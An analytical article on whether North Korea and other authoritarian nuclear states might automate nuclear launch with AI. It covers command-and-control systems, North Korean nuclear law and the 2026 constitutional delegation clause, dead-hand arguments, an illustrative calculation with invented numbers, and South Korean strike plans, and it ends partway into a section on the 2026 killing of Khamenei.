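# Would authoritarian states such as North Korea connect AI to nuclear weapons? Incentives, evidence and deterrence theory

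## How nuclear weapons are controlled and where AI could enter

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2024), found that all nine have shown interest in bringing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces. It is much less clear what they would let AI do in their nuclear forces. As of October 2025, North Korea, Russia, India and Israel had taken no clear official position on this, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025). The question is most pressing for the states that are not democracies, especially North Korea, because one ruler there can decide it in private.

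"Connecting AI to nuclear weapons" can refer to a program that sorts satellite photographs, a chatbot that drafts options for a general, a computer that steers a warhead, or a machine that launches a missile without human approval. Only the last of these takes the launch decision away from people, although the program that sorts photographs may still change what they decide. Automated launch, in the strict sense, means a system that, once switched on, can fire nuclear weapons without a further human decision.

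Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the large system of people, rules, sensors and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) repeats an estimate that the American version consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. China's is simpler and has less old hardware, as Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) point out in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, while India and Pakistan keep their command hubs close to the political centre, which raises the worry that a single strike could disable the whole system. Most of what outsiders know in detail is about the American system. Of the three countries surveyed in Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), the United States had published by far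 the most, and North Korea is more secretive than any of them.

### Rules, learning and language

NC3 has used automation since the Cold War. The early systems were rule-based, meaning that they followed rules engineers had written in advance. A rule might raise the alarm if a heat source is brighter than a set level and climbs along the path of a ballistic missile. The same input always gives the same output, and engineers can look up which rule set off an alarm. The weakness of these systems is that someone has to rewrite the rules whenever the world changes in a way the engineers did not foresee. SIPRI counts such programs as a kind of AI, but many other writers do not, so experts can correctly say either that AI has been in nuclear systems for decades or that it is only now arriving, depending on which definition they use.

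In machine learning, an algorithm learns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. Given many recordings of missile launches and of things that resemble launches, for instance, it adjusts a set of numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the known answers. The trained model then applies those parameters to new signals. Deep learning, the version behind most recent progress, stacks many layers of these calculations and works especially well with images, speech and acoustic or electromagnetic signals. But a large model can have billions of parameters, which makes it hard to tell why a given input led to a given output. An opponent can also cause errors by tampering with the training data or the live input. Su and colleagues describe a further concern as common, that history offers very few nuclear crises to train on.

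A language model is a deep-learning model trained on large amounts of text. The same model can summarise an intelligence file, answer questions about it and propose what to do next. It can also produce false statements as fluently as true ones, and SIPRI listed this unreliability in 2024 among the factors that might slow adoption by states. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, described systems that plan, reason and carry out complex work by themselves, and expected military versions to generate and compare courses of action in seconds.

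### One decision, from first alarm to impact

Suppose a state's satellites detect the heat of rocket engines over enemy territory. An intercontinental missile reaches its target in less than thirty minutes, and a missile from a neighbouring country takes far less, so the whole response has to fit into that time.

The first step is to detect a launch. American infrared satellites do this within minutes of lift-off, and ground radars track the missile through the middle of its flight (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). Rule-based software already identifies the launch and calculates the trajectory, and human operators check both. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) therefore describes today's warning systems as semi-automated. Machine learning could also tell real warheads from decoys, or find a launch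 in more data than a human shift could read, but a human operator would still confirm that the alarm is genuine.

Someone then has to work out what the alarm means. At NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, a program called Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that used to be held in separate systems. Machines are well suited to merging data, but people still have to judge whether the resulting picture makes sense given everything else they know. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system, Oko, reported an American missile attack, which the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged to be a false alarm.

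If the attack looks real, staff officers brief the leader on what has happened, which forces can respond, and what each response would probably lead to. AI could simulate the enemy's next move or update the list of targets as reports come in, and a language model could write the briefing. General Anthony Cotton, when he was head of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, called AI central to modernising NC3, with decision support among its uses. Advisers would still debate the options and choose which to present to the leader, but people under time pressure tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a habit known as automation bias.

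The decision itself is short. A person decides whether to use nuclear weapons and chooses among the options. If a machine took over this step, launch would be automated. The principle that a person must always make this decision is called "human in the loop". The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 to maintain human control over the decision, but Cortino and Murphy note that no legal framework binds nuclear-armed states to do so. Governments may also interpret the principle differently. The American commitment covers all actions "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision. Read literally, "informing" covers every step from the warning screen onward. Other governments may mean only the final yes or no, and Su and colleagues found that states have yet to specify which actions humans must control.

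A launch order must reach the nuclear forces, and they must be able to verify that it is authentic. The United States sends it as a coded message over cables, radio, satellites and aircraft to missile silos, bombers and submarines. Much of this has long been automatic. In the 1960s the United States built a rocket to broadcast launch codes from the air if the leadership had no other way to send them. The rocket only transmitted the leadership's decision. Saltini and colleagues see a possible role for AI in sending orders, because a program can find a new route around damaged or jammed links far faster than a person can. The leader would still give the order, and a crew would still authenticate it.

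A crew usually launches the weapon after comparing codes and following a set procedure. A state could replace the crew with a remote link that fires when it receives the leader's order. A human would still make the decision to launch, but there would no longer be a crew who could hesitate or refuse.

After launch, a computer guides the missile to its target, and this stage has been automated since the first ballistic missiles. Newer AI techniques could help a weapon recognise its target or manoeuvre past defences. Saalman lists China's DF-26 missile and its hypersonic glide vehicles, which steer during flight, among the nuclear-related systems that appear to use AI in this way. Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-armed underwater drone designed to travel to its target without a crew. A person still has to launch it, so a headline about an "autonomous nuclear weapon" may refer only to how the weapon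 navigates.

AI is most likely to appear first in warning and decision support, followed by targeting. Saltini and colleagues infer this order from American official documents, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* gives the same one. By September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described the integration as under way and the safeguards as missing. Each step also feeds the next, so a mistaken detection carries over into the merged picture and then the briefing, and it may look like an established fact by the time it reaches the leader.

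### Always and never

Every link in this chain must ensure that the weapons always fire when the rightful authority orders it and never fire otherwise, whether through accident, theft or mutiny. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never problem, and Narang (2020) draws on it to describe the command systems of regional nuclear powers. Spare radios, airborne command posts and missiles kept ready to launch serve the "always" half, which specialists call positive control. Coded locks, separate storage for warheads and rules that require two officers to act serve the "never" half, or negative control. Strengthening one tends to weaken the other. For example, a lock that stops a rebellious colonel will also stop a loyal one who has lost touch with the capital.

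Under centralised control, which Feaver calls assertive, only the leader can release nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* starts from the fact that American law and practice give this power to the president alone. This arrangement guards well against a rogue officer, but it makes the "always" requirement, that the weapons can be used whenever they are ordered, depend on the leader's survival and on communications from wherever the leader is.

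Delegation gives subordinate officers authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, for instance if the capital has been destroyed. The force can then respond even if the leader is dead, but an officer who hears nothing from the capital has to judge whether the cause is a nuclear strike or a communications failure. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that letting lower-level commanders use the weapons early in a crisis makes unintended escalation more likely, even if neither side formally crosses the other's red lines. Narang suggests that some states will change their arrangements during a crisis, because they cannot risk the force failing when they need it most.

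With automated launch, the ruler would not have to trust any officer, and retaliation would not depend on the ruler's survival. Preventing an accidental or unauthorized launch would then depend on sensors and code.

News reports often confuse such a machine with two other arrangements. One is a law that orders people to retaliate automatically, though they may not obey. The other is delegated authority, which leaves an officer to judge whether the stated conditions hold. Either can form part of a "dead hand", any arrangement that makes retaliation possible after the leadership is dead or cut off. The best-known example, the Soviet Perimeter system, by most accounts left the last step to duty officers.

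### Deterrence and the fear of a first blow

A dead hand is appealing because of how deterrence works. A state deters an attack by convincing the attacker that it would lose more than it could gain. A government that expects to lose its own capital in return has good reason not to destroy its enemy's. The threat is credible only if the victim can still retaliate after being attacked. Retaliation by forces that have survived an attack is called a second strike, and the usual example is a submarine that fires from the open ocean after the bases at home have been destroyed.

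A decapitation strike targets the people who give the orders. If conventional missiles kill or trap a ruler and the top generals in their bunker before they can order a launch, an intact arsenal may never be fired. Such a strike is more tempting when control is centralised than when launch authority is delegated.

A state that doubts whether its forces or leaders would survive an attack may turn to launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before they land. A president might, for example, launch the missiles in their silos while the enemy's warheads are still ten minutes away. This saves the missiles from destruction, but the decision relies on the sensors being right. AI can add to the pressure to adopt this posture even if it has no role in launch decisions. Su and colleagues warn that a state may do so if it fears losing its ability to strike back after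 an attack. Five years earlier, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) had pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* that a rival's investment in AI could cause such fear even before the technology works.

The danger depends on crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Two countries that keep their missiles on hidden submarines have this stability because either could still retaliate after a surprise attack. If each country instead has only a few missiles, at sites the other has mapped, both have a reason to strike first because the one that waits could lose all its missiles.

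A dictator with a small arsenal and a powerful enemy has reason to worry about most of these things at once, and experts disagree about what he would do. Some expect a ruler who fears a decapitation strike to automate launch, so that an attacker would gain nothing by killing him. Others think he would insist on keeping the decision in human hands, preferably his own. Still others expect a person to keep giving the order while AI increasingly shapes what that person sees, hears and believes beforehand.

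## What North Korean law says about who may launch, and when

A North Korean law of April 2013 gave Kim Jong Un sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Its replacement, passed in September 2022, added conditions for striking first and a clause about an "automatic" strike. The constitution that became public in May 2026 allows Kim to delegate his authority to a command body. None of these texts binds Kim the way a law binds an elected government. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) points out that the legislature that passed the 2022 law is largely symbolic, and that its vote is unlikely to stop Pyongyang from changing course. The texts are still the best public evidence of how Kim wants his enemies and his own officers to think the weapons work.

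### From the 2013 law to the 2022 law

The 2013 law followed North Korea's third nuclear test by about two months. Under its Article 4, the armed forces could use nuclear weapons only on the final command of their supreme commander, Kim. Cheon (2019), in *DPRK's NC3 System*, found nothing in the law about delegating this authority, and no published document on who would give the order in an emergency. The weapons' stated purpose was to deter or answer an attack by a nuclear-armed state. The law ruled out using them against countries without nuclear weapons unless those countries joined such an attack.

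The Supreme People's Assembly, North Korea's parliament, replaced this law on 8 September 2022. In CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, Ellen Kim counted five situations in which the new law permits nuclear use:

- an attack with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction
- a strike, nuclear or not, on the leadership or the nuclear command
- a lethal military attack on important strategic targets
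- an operational need to stop a war from expanding or to seize the initiative in it
- a catastrophic crisis for the existence of the state and the safety of its people

In the first three situations, an imminent attack is enough to allow a launch. Davenport read the wording as loose enough to allow a pre-emptive nuclear strike, or first use against a country without nuclear weapons.

Article 3 of the 2022 law deals with command. Its first clause places the nuclear forces under Kim's "monolithic command" as head of the State Affairs Commission, the country's top state body, and no longer as supreme commander of the army. The second creates a nuclear command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to help him decide to use nuclear weapons and carry out that decision. Under the last clause, if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command and control system, "a nuclear strike shall be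 launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance.

Kim holds both posts, but Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defence researcher, argued in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* that the change of title moves the decision from the military to the national level, where political consequences count alongside military effects. Shane Smith and Paul Bernstein, researchers at American military institutes, suspected in 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* that the change also has to do with Kim's relations with his generals, and that he is unlikely to give them a larger role.

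The nuclear analyst Ankit Panda, writing in 19FortyFive's *North Korea Showcases to the World Its Dangerous Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, considered the automatic clause the most important novelty. He took it as a warning to Washington and Seoul that they would face retaliation even if they killed Kim or cut him off from his forces, whether with bombs or by cyber-attack. Under the law, Kim may strike first if he sees an attack on the leadership coming, and a strike is supposed to follow if an attack damages his means of command, whether or not he can still order it.

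### The mistaken reports of May 2026

In May 2026 several news outlets reported that North Korea had just amended its constitution to order an automatic nuclear strike if a foreign attack killed Kim (e.g. ARY News, *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked*, 2026; IBTimes UK, *Launch to Whom?*). As proof, these two outlets quoted or paraphrased what they took to be a new version of Article 3 of the nuclear forces law.

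The sentence was more than three and a half years old. Davenport had quoted it in October 2022 from the law North Korea published that September. Neither Article 89 of the constitution, which covers nuclear command, nor the constitution's chapter on national defence orders an automatic strike. In the translation by North Korea Leadership Watch, a website that follows the country's elite, Article 89 makes the chairman of the State Affairs Commission supreme commander and gives him command authority over the nuclear forces. It also provides that he "may delegate authority over the use of nuclear weapons" to a state nuclear command body.

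The mix-up probably arose because journalists explained the new constitutional article, on which South Korean intelligence officers had briefed their parliament, by setting the older law beside it. Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* makes the mistake in its headline but attributes the automatic clause to the correct law further down. North Korea's parliament had adopted the amendments in March and the South Korean government released a copy in early May, but readers had no official North Korean text to check until Pyongyang put the constitution online on 10 November. According to Reddy (2026), in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers*, the official version confirmed the changes to Kim's authority and the country's territory that the press had already reported.

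The reports were also wrong about the trigger. The 2022 clause applies when an attack endangers the command system, and it does not mention Kim's death. His death from a heart attack would not meet that condition, although ARY News reported that missiles would be launched if he were eliminated "for any reason". An air strike on a few command posts might meet it even if Kim were unharmed. A sensor can detect an explosion or a dead telephone line, but deciding whether the command system as a whole is "in danger" takes judgement. This is one reason to doubt that the drafters intended a machine to make that decision.

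### What "automatically" can mean

The word could describe an order that officers must carry out at once. It could also describe a machine that sends the order or fires the missiles itself.

In their 38 North article, Smith and Bernstein favour the interpretation that Kim would prepare or record an order while he was still in control. If he feared that an attack was about to remove him, the order would go out to his commanders, who would fire whatever weapons were available from set sites at set targets. Smith and Bernstein read the clause about the command organisation as keeping "humans in the loop", because its members assist Kim throughout. They admit that this fits awkwardly with a plan decided in advance, which leaves little to assist with, and conclude that surviving leaders are probably not meant to review the plan. People would still carry out the strike, but they might be acting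 on a decision that Kim alone had made before he died.

Lee, in the APLN commentary, compared the clause to the Soviet Perimeter system instead. As he describes it, once an attack has disabled the leadership, Perimeter launches a command rocket that sends a firing order to all the surviving missiles. He thought it might be excessive to read delegation into the clause, but predicted that North Korea would probably try to build a system like Perimeter in the long term, depending on its technology. Such a system might still need duty officers.

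The limited evidence about North Korea's equipment suggests that a launch would depend on people rather than machines. North Korea announced in 2014 that it had automated its launch systems and unified their command, so it was officially using the word "automated" years before the 2022 law. But in 2019 Cheon reported that, according to former officers who had defected, computers in the army linked only the general staff and the corps, and lower levels relied on telephones, radio and couriers. The defectors had never taken part in an exercise with an automated system. Their evidence is now old, and Cheon thought the nuclear forces probably had a separate, better network. Lee adds that North Korea's early warning is weak. A machine meant to detect an attack on the leadership would need good sensors more than a human staff would.

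Cheon considered it highly likely that North Korea keeps warheads and missiles apart in peacetime. He found reasonable one account in which a Workers' Party organ holds the warheads and a special unit would take them to the missiles and mount them. If so, no computer could carry out a nuclear strike by surprise, because people would first have to move the warheads to the launchers. An automated system could carry out a nuclear strike only after Kim had ordered the weapons assembled, most likely in a crisis.

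For *North Korean Nuclear Command and Control* (2022), Smith and Bernstein asked the more than 20 specialists they interviewed about a dead hand with no human in the loop. Most doubted that it was viable for North Korea, but Smith and Bernstein would not rule it out. They finished the study in August 2022, a month before the law appeared, so the interviewees had not seen its automatic clause. Even so, a standing order to officers would explain the clause without assuming that North Korea has equipment it is not known to have, such as a machine that launches missiles on its own.

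### Delegation: a new rule or an old practice?

Even if Article 89 is not about automatic launch, its provision on delegation may still be important. Experts disagree about how new this provision is. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) calls it the first time North Korea has mentioned delegation in connection with nuclear command. The previous constitution gave the chairman command of all the armed forces and had no separate provision for nuclear weapons. The Institute thinks North Korea may be moving towards a more decentralised system, which would weaken South Korean plans to strike the leadership and the missiles.

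38 North's *Quick Take*, by contrast, considers it highly probable that nothing has changed in practice and that the article "merely codifies" existing plans for war or a decapitation strike. On this account, North Korea has probably had such arrangements for years, along with similar ones for its conventional forces, and the 2022 law already contained them.

The last point is the weakest. The 2022 law created a body to assist Kim, not to decide in his place. Smith and Bernstein found nothing in the law to suggest that Kim meant to pass launch authority to a successor, and Lee was also reluctant to read delegation into it. The Institute therefore seems right about the published wording, but the practice may be older. A government that fears decapitation has good reason to keep a secret plan for it, and Cheon thought in 2019 that North Korea probably had one.

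Article 89 allows Kim to delegate but does not require it. The Institute writes at one point that he "should" delegate, but its side-by-side comparison of the old and new articles has "may", as does the translation by North Korea Leadership Watch. The Institute concedes that nobody knows whether he would. *Quick Take* describes the delegated power as authority for a counterstrike, but Article 89 has no such limit, so on paper Kim could also delegate the power of first use. The article also does not specify when a delegation begins or ends, or how officers would verify it.

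Article 89 also has a practical gap, because Kim can delegate only while he is alive and able to communicate. If a missile hits his bunker without warning before he has signed anything, the article gives his generals no authority to launch. The automatic clause of 2022 covers that case, so the two provisions may work together, with Article 89 applying in a crisis that builds slowly and the 2022 clause in a sudden attack.

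### The nuclear trigger

Both provisions depend on orders reaching the launchers. North Korea calls the system that is supposed to manage its nuclear weapons as a whole Haekpangasoe, or "nuclear trigger". State media first used the name in March 2023. In April 2024 they reported a drill that brought large rocket launchers into the system. The crews practised switching to a nuclear counterattack after an alarm and then fired at an island target.

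The Ninth Congress of the Workers' Party, held from 19 to 25 February 2026, made the system more permanent. An analysis from the Swedish Institute of International Affairs describes the system as an integrated command structure designed for "automated and prompt" nuclear responses. The party undertook in its congress report to activate and test an integrated nuclear crisis response system, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Seeks Nuclear Recognition for U.S. Talks*. This appears to be the same system or a part of it. The party also promised further drills to build confidence that the arsenal would work in operation.

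The word "automated" is again vague. It could mean that software sends an alarm to every unit at once, checks that an order is genuine and assigns targets, all of which would speed up a strike that Kim had ordered. The public descriptions don't show that the system can start a strike by itself. The promise of a test suggests that the crisis response system was not yet fully in service in February 2026.

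A fast and reliable link would reduce Kim's need to delegate. If his orders reach every launcher in seconds, he can keep the decision to himself until very late in a crisis. But American and South Korean forces would try to break the link by jamming it and attacking the cables and command posts.

### The command options

All of these arrangements face a problem that is as much political as technical, because anyone besides Kim who can order a launch becomes a possible rival. Smith and Bernstein's 2022 study sets out five ways of dealing with this. Their "automatic" model is the prepared order described above, not automated launch. It suits one-man rule best because only Kim ever holds the authority to launch, but it also gives his enemies the strongest reason to kill him before he can send the order.

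Under what the two researchers call devolution, Kim would name a successor who could take over the nuclear forces, decide on retaliation and end the war. The successor would need a separate command post and enough training to run the forces, and officers would have to know in advance whose orders to obey, so the arrangement could not stay secret for long. Most of the North Korea watchers the researchers interviewed expected any heir to be Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong. But an heir could become a rival to Kim, and might choose not to retaliate to save his or her own life. In 2022 the researchers found no clear evidence that Kim had chosen devolution.

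Military commanders could receive authority instead. In the milder version, Kim decides to use nuclear weapons and leaves the details to his officers. An attack could kill him before he handed over authority, but if he did so too early, he could lose control of a crisis he might have survived. In the stronger version, pre-delegation, officers receive conditional authority beforehand, probably at the start of a crisis, in case they lose contact with him. This makes the force hardest to paralyse, but it also makes a mistaken launch more likely, since a local commander may know very little about what is happening elsewhere. Kim would also have to accept that other people can decide to use nuclear weapons, which is hard to imagine because he has replaced his senior officers far more often than his father or grandfather did.

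The last option is a hybrid, in which Kim delegates launch authority to a few elite units with short-range weapons but keeps control of the missiles that can reach Japan, Guam and the United States. Smith and Bernstein thought North Korea might be moving this way, though they called the evidence murky and warned against relying on any one model. Kim could also switch between models, delegating more if he feared an American attack and less if he feared a coup.

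Article 89 does not quite match any of the five. A committee appointed by Kim could take over without any one member being his heir, which would reduce the political risk of devolution. This would work only if the committee's members were not with Kim when he was bombed.

Narang and Panda (2017), in *Command and Control in North Korea*, had expected such a switch five years earlier. They argued that Kim keeps tight control in peacetime, and that keeping the weapons unassembled helps because many people would have to cooperate to fire one. In a crisis, units with little experience of handling the weapons have to assemble and move them. The enemy then jams their radios, and a commander cut off from Pyongyang may fear losing the missiles before he can fire them. Narang and Panda concluded that the wartime system is probably "fail-deadly", meaning that the weapons fire if something goes wrong.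 Kim would also have reason to use them early, while he could still be sure his orders were getting through.

This was inference, and parts of it are now out of date. Narang and Panda thought North Korea was unlikely to publish a formal doctrine because ambiguity served it well, but it published one five years later. They also thought Kim would not need to involve the conventional army, because they expected him to aim his first nuclear strikes at Guam or at military bases in the region, using longer-range missiles under a few trusted officers. North Korea's growing force of short-range weapons has made that much less certain.

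### More launchers in more places

According to 38 North's *North Korea Tests New Theater Launch Platforms* (2026), Kim received 50 new road-mobile launchers in mid-February 2026 for the KN-25, a short-range ballistic missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. The party congress later that month called for more nuclear weapons and more of the existing delivery systems. It also planned to put nuclear weapons on surface ships and submarines.

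Spreading weapons over many vehicles and vessels makes them harder to destroy but also harder to command. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a launcher that moves to a remote valley to survive may lose contact with headquarters and be unable to join the retaliation. The Institute considers the option to delegate launch authority probably necessary for such a force, but not sufficient. Smith and Bernstein argue that a single prepared order is good only for an all-or-nothing strike. If Kim wanted to fire a few small weapons at an airfield, wait for the reaction and then decide whether to continue, somebody would have to follow the battle and adjust, and he could hardly do this himself for dozens of units under fire. Someone with the authority to order a ceasefire would also have to remain.

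The problem is worst at sea, where a submarine has to carry its nuclear missiles assembled. In 2017 Narang and Panda saw no sign that North Korea had built the equipment to communicate reliably with a submarine on patrol. Some of Smith and Bernstein's interviewees suggested that captains might leave port with orders to fire at preset targets unless a cancellation arrived within a certain time. Others thought this too risky for Pyongyang. Cheon considered a similar arrangement, in which Kim sets the target and the hour beforehand, and noted that cancelling the mission would be very hard. Under orders like these, people would still carry out every step, but they would launch unless the orders were cancelled.

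North Korea probably has far fewer warheads than it would need to arm all of these weapons. SIPRI estimated that at the start of 2025 North Korea had assembled about 50 warheads and had enough fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium at the core of a weapon, for up to 40 more. These figures rest on outside estimates of how much material the country's plants have produced. There are about as many new KN-25 launchers as assembled warheads, and North Korea also has longer-range missiles. Many of these weapons must therefore carry conventional warheads, and an American or South Korean officer who sees one on the move may be unable to tell which kind it has. A strike aimed at a conventional battery could hit a nuclear one, whose commander might already have permission to fire.

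## The case that a threatened dictator would automate launch

The argument starts from the fear of decapitation. A ruler who alone can order a nuclear strike may be killed before he gives the order, and he may not trust his officers to give it for him. An automated system could launch the weapons without him or his officers.

No single author makes the whole argument, and some of those who supplied parts of it think acting on it would be a disaster. The parts still fit together well, and the argument seems to apply best to North Korea.

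### From doubtful retaliation to a machine

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that the more a country fears it could not retaliate without automation, the more attractive automation becomes. A country with missiles safely at sea can wait to confirm an alarm, because it could still retaliate if the attack were real. But missing a real attack is the greater danger for a country that might lose all its nuclear weapons in the first wave, so it will tolerate more false alarms.

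East Asian specialists had reached a similar view in SIPRI's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), where they saw AI as strongly attractive to states with poor early warning and small arsenals. If such a state also doubts that its people would respond in time, AI offers a way to supplement or even replace its older systems. North Korea fits this description in its early warning and the size of its arsenal.

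Delegating launch authority would solve much of this problem, but officers might refuse to fire. An Asia Times report on the SIPRI volume's launch in Seoul cited Albert Speer, who undermined Hitler's orders to destroy Germany's infrastructure in 1945, while Hitler was still alive. An officer in Pyongyang who hears that Kim Jong Un is dead, and who expects American missiles in reply to his own, would have even less reason to obey. Officers could also use their authority too early, or against the ruler himself. Lora Saalman, who edited the volume, said at the Seoul event that some countries trust "the human factor" less than others and are less willing to delegate.

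An automated system would seem to remove both dangers. Michiru Nishida, an arms control adviser at Japan's foreign ministry, told the same audience that North Korea would ultimately want an automated dead hand, as the strongest deterrent against decapitation. Nishida did not know whether it could get the technology, and Asia Times knew of no evidence that Kim was building such a system. James Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argued more generally that an authoritarian regime that fears a coup or foreign interference may automate its nuclear forces so that only a small circle of trusted officials is involved. He named China, North Korea and Pakistan as examples. He added that such a regime would worry less about the ethical risks, and would assume the worst about its enemies once it thought its survival was at stake. His historical example, a Soviet computer program,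 supports the argument only weakly, because the program was meant to warn of an American attack and could not launch anything.

The political scientist Khang Vu gives the most concrete version of this case in *North Korea's Risky Bet on Military AI*, a 2026 article for The Diplomat. Vu imagines nuclear weapons that North Korea has trained to identify targets and to retaliate on their own if they lose contact with the leadership. An enemy that killed Kim would then still face a nuclear strike, so neither side could attack the other safely. Vu considers this a bad idea because the AI could mistake a temporary loss of communication for a decapitation strike, and he wants humans always involved in the launch decision. He also presents automated launch as a small change from present practice, but he assumes that North Korea has already delegated launch authority to field commanders, which the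 published record does not establish.

A ruler has a reason to automate launch only if he fears both a coup and decapitation. Horowitz and colleagues mention the fear of a coup in a passage about crewless aircraft and other vehicles that could carry nuclear weapons. Replacing missile crews with a remote link protects a ruler from mutiny while he is alive, but it doesn't help once he is dead. If he fears only decapitation, he can delegate launch authority to officers he trusts.

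An automated launch system could follow a simple rule, such as firing if no signal has come from the capital for an hour and sensors there have registered large explosions. Horowitz and colleagues were writing mostly about rule-based automation, and in 2019 they judged machine learning too immature for nuclear operations. Vu doubts that North Korea has the advanced chips and electricity to train AI on a large scale, but a simple rule needs very little of either. It does need reliable sensors and missiles with warheads already mounted.

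### A comparison with invented numbers

A rough calculation shows which assumptions the argument depends on. All its numbers are invented and describe a single serious crisis. The first row assumes that the enemy has killed the ruler before he could give an order.

| | Centralised control | Delegation | Automated launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of retaliation after decapitation | 5% | 60% | 80% |
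| Risk that officers turn on the ruler or fire against his wishes | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Risk of a mistaken launch | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

Delegation is at only 60% in the first row because some officers would be dead, cut off or unwilling. The machine is below 100% because its sensors and links can fail. Its risk of disobedience is above zero because a technician could tamper with it.

Retaliation after a ruler's death doesn't help him, so he benefits only if the prospect of it deters the enemy from attacking. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the enemy would try to kill him if it expected no retaliation, and that this chance falls linearly to zero as retaliation becomes certain. If retaliation is 5% likely under centralised control, the risk of an attack is 10% × (1 − 0.05), or 9.5%. Delegation lowers the risk to 4% if it makes retaliation 60% likely, and automation lowers it to 2% if it makes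 retaliation 80% likely.

A decapitation strike, a revolt by his officers or a mistaken launch would each probably end the dictator's rule. The three risks are small enough that adding them gives a good approximation of his total risk, which is 10.6% for centralised control, 10% for delegation and 6% for automated launch. On these numbers, a ruler who cares only about his own survival should automate launch, even though automated launch is thirty times as likely as centralised control to start a nuclear war by mistake.

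The result is sensitive to these assumptions. If the threat of attack is 2% instead of 10%, the totals become 3%, 6.8% and 4.4%, and he does best to keep the decision to himself. Automation becomes safer than centralised control at a threat of just under 4%. At the 10% threat, delegation becomes safer than automation if officers are loyal enough that the risk of disobedience is below 1%, or if the machine's risk of a mistaken launch is above 7%.

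Nobody, including Kim, knows the real values. The calculation also assumes that the enemy knows about the machine and believes it would work, which may be hard to arrange. It does show that the argument holds only if the threat is high, officers are disloyal and the machine is fairly reliable.

### Kill Chain and the plan to strike the leadership

South Korea threatens Kim as a matter of official policy. It has no nuclear weapons and relies on three linked conventional plans dating from early 2013, which Clint Work, a Korea specialist, described in *Navigating South Korea's Plan for Preemption* (2023). Under the first, Kill Chain, South Korean missiles and stealth aircraft would destroy North Korean nuclear and missile sites if a nuclear launch seemed imminent. Under the second, a missile defence system would try to intercept any missiles that got through. Under the third, Massive Punishment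 and Retaliation, South Korea would answer a nuclear attack with strikes on targets including the North Korean leadership, possibly using special forces as well as missiles. In December 2017, according to Asia Times, South Korea also set up a brigade of 1,000 commandos for decapitation missions against that leadership.

On paper, South Korea would target Kim only after he had used nuclear or other unconventional weapons. But its retaliation plan uses the same family of Hyunmoo missiles as Kill Chain, its plan for pre-emptive strikes on missile sites. From inside a bunker, the first explosions of a pre-emptive strike could therefore look like the start of an attack on the leadership. North Korea's 2022 law allows nuclear use even when such an attack is only imminent.

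South Korea is using AI to carry out these plans faster. *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (Choi, 2026) lists AI-based target identification, tracking algorithms and systems for engaging several targets at once among the planned improvements to Kill Chain. They are meant to speed up strike decisions and reduce errors. For the retaliation plan, South Korea wants AI that manages the target list and assesses damage automatically. The defence ministry and its procurement agency have raised the budget for AI-based command, intelligence analysis, target identification and autonomous driving to 142.7 billion won for 2026, four times the 2025 figure.

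Software that searches satellite and drone images could hurt North Korea most by finding its mobile launchers. These launchers survive because an enemy has to find one and track it until a weapon arrives. The software can cover far more road than human analysts can, and may spot a launcher as it leaves its tunnel. Horowitz and colleagues accept that machine learning could in principle help find launchers, but point to its limits, because a disarming strike needs the positions of all the launchers in real time. If an image is twenty minutes old, the launcher it shows may be gone by the time a missile arrives.

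Kim cannot test how well the South Korean system works, so he has to act on what he believes about it. Choi warns that Pyongyang may escalate early if it thinks the system could find and destroy its arsenal and that it has very little time to act. South Korea's AI could therefore push North Korea towards riskier arrangements even though it controls no nuclear weapons. It is unclear which arrangement Kim would choose. Work cites Ankit Panda's warning that talk of pre-emption could lead Kim to delegate nuclear authority in a crisis, but Panda was worried about delegation to officers, not to a machine.

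### What Pyongyang could learn from the killing of Khamenei

On 28 February 2026 Israeli aircraft struck the compound in Tehran where Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was meeting the country's top defence officials. *Killing Khamenei* (Usher, 2026) reports that the United States had told Israel where he was. The strike also killed the commander of the Revolutionary Guard, the defence minister, the army's chief of staff and the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council. That day, Donald Trump presented Khamenei's death as a chance for Iranians to take back their country (Gambrell, Toropin and colleagues, 2026, *Trump calls death of Ayatollah Ali Khamenei the 'single greatest chance'*). About two months earlier, American special forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

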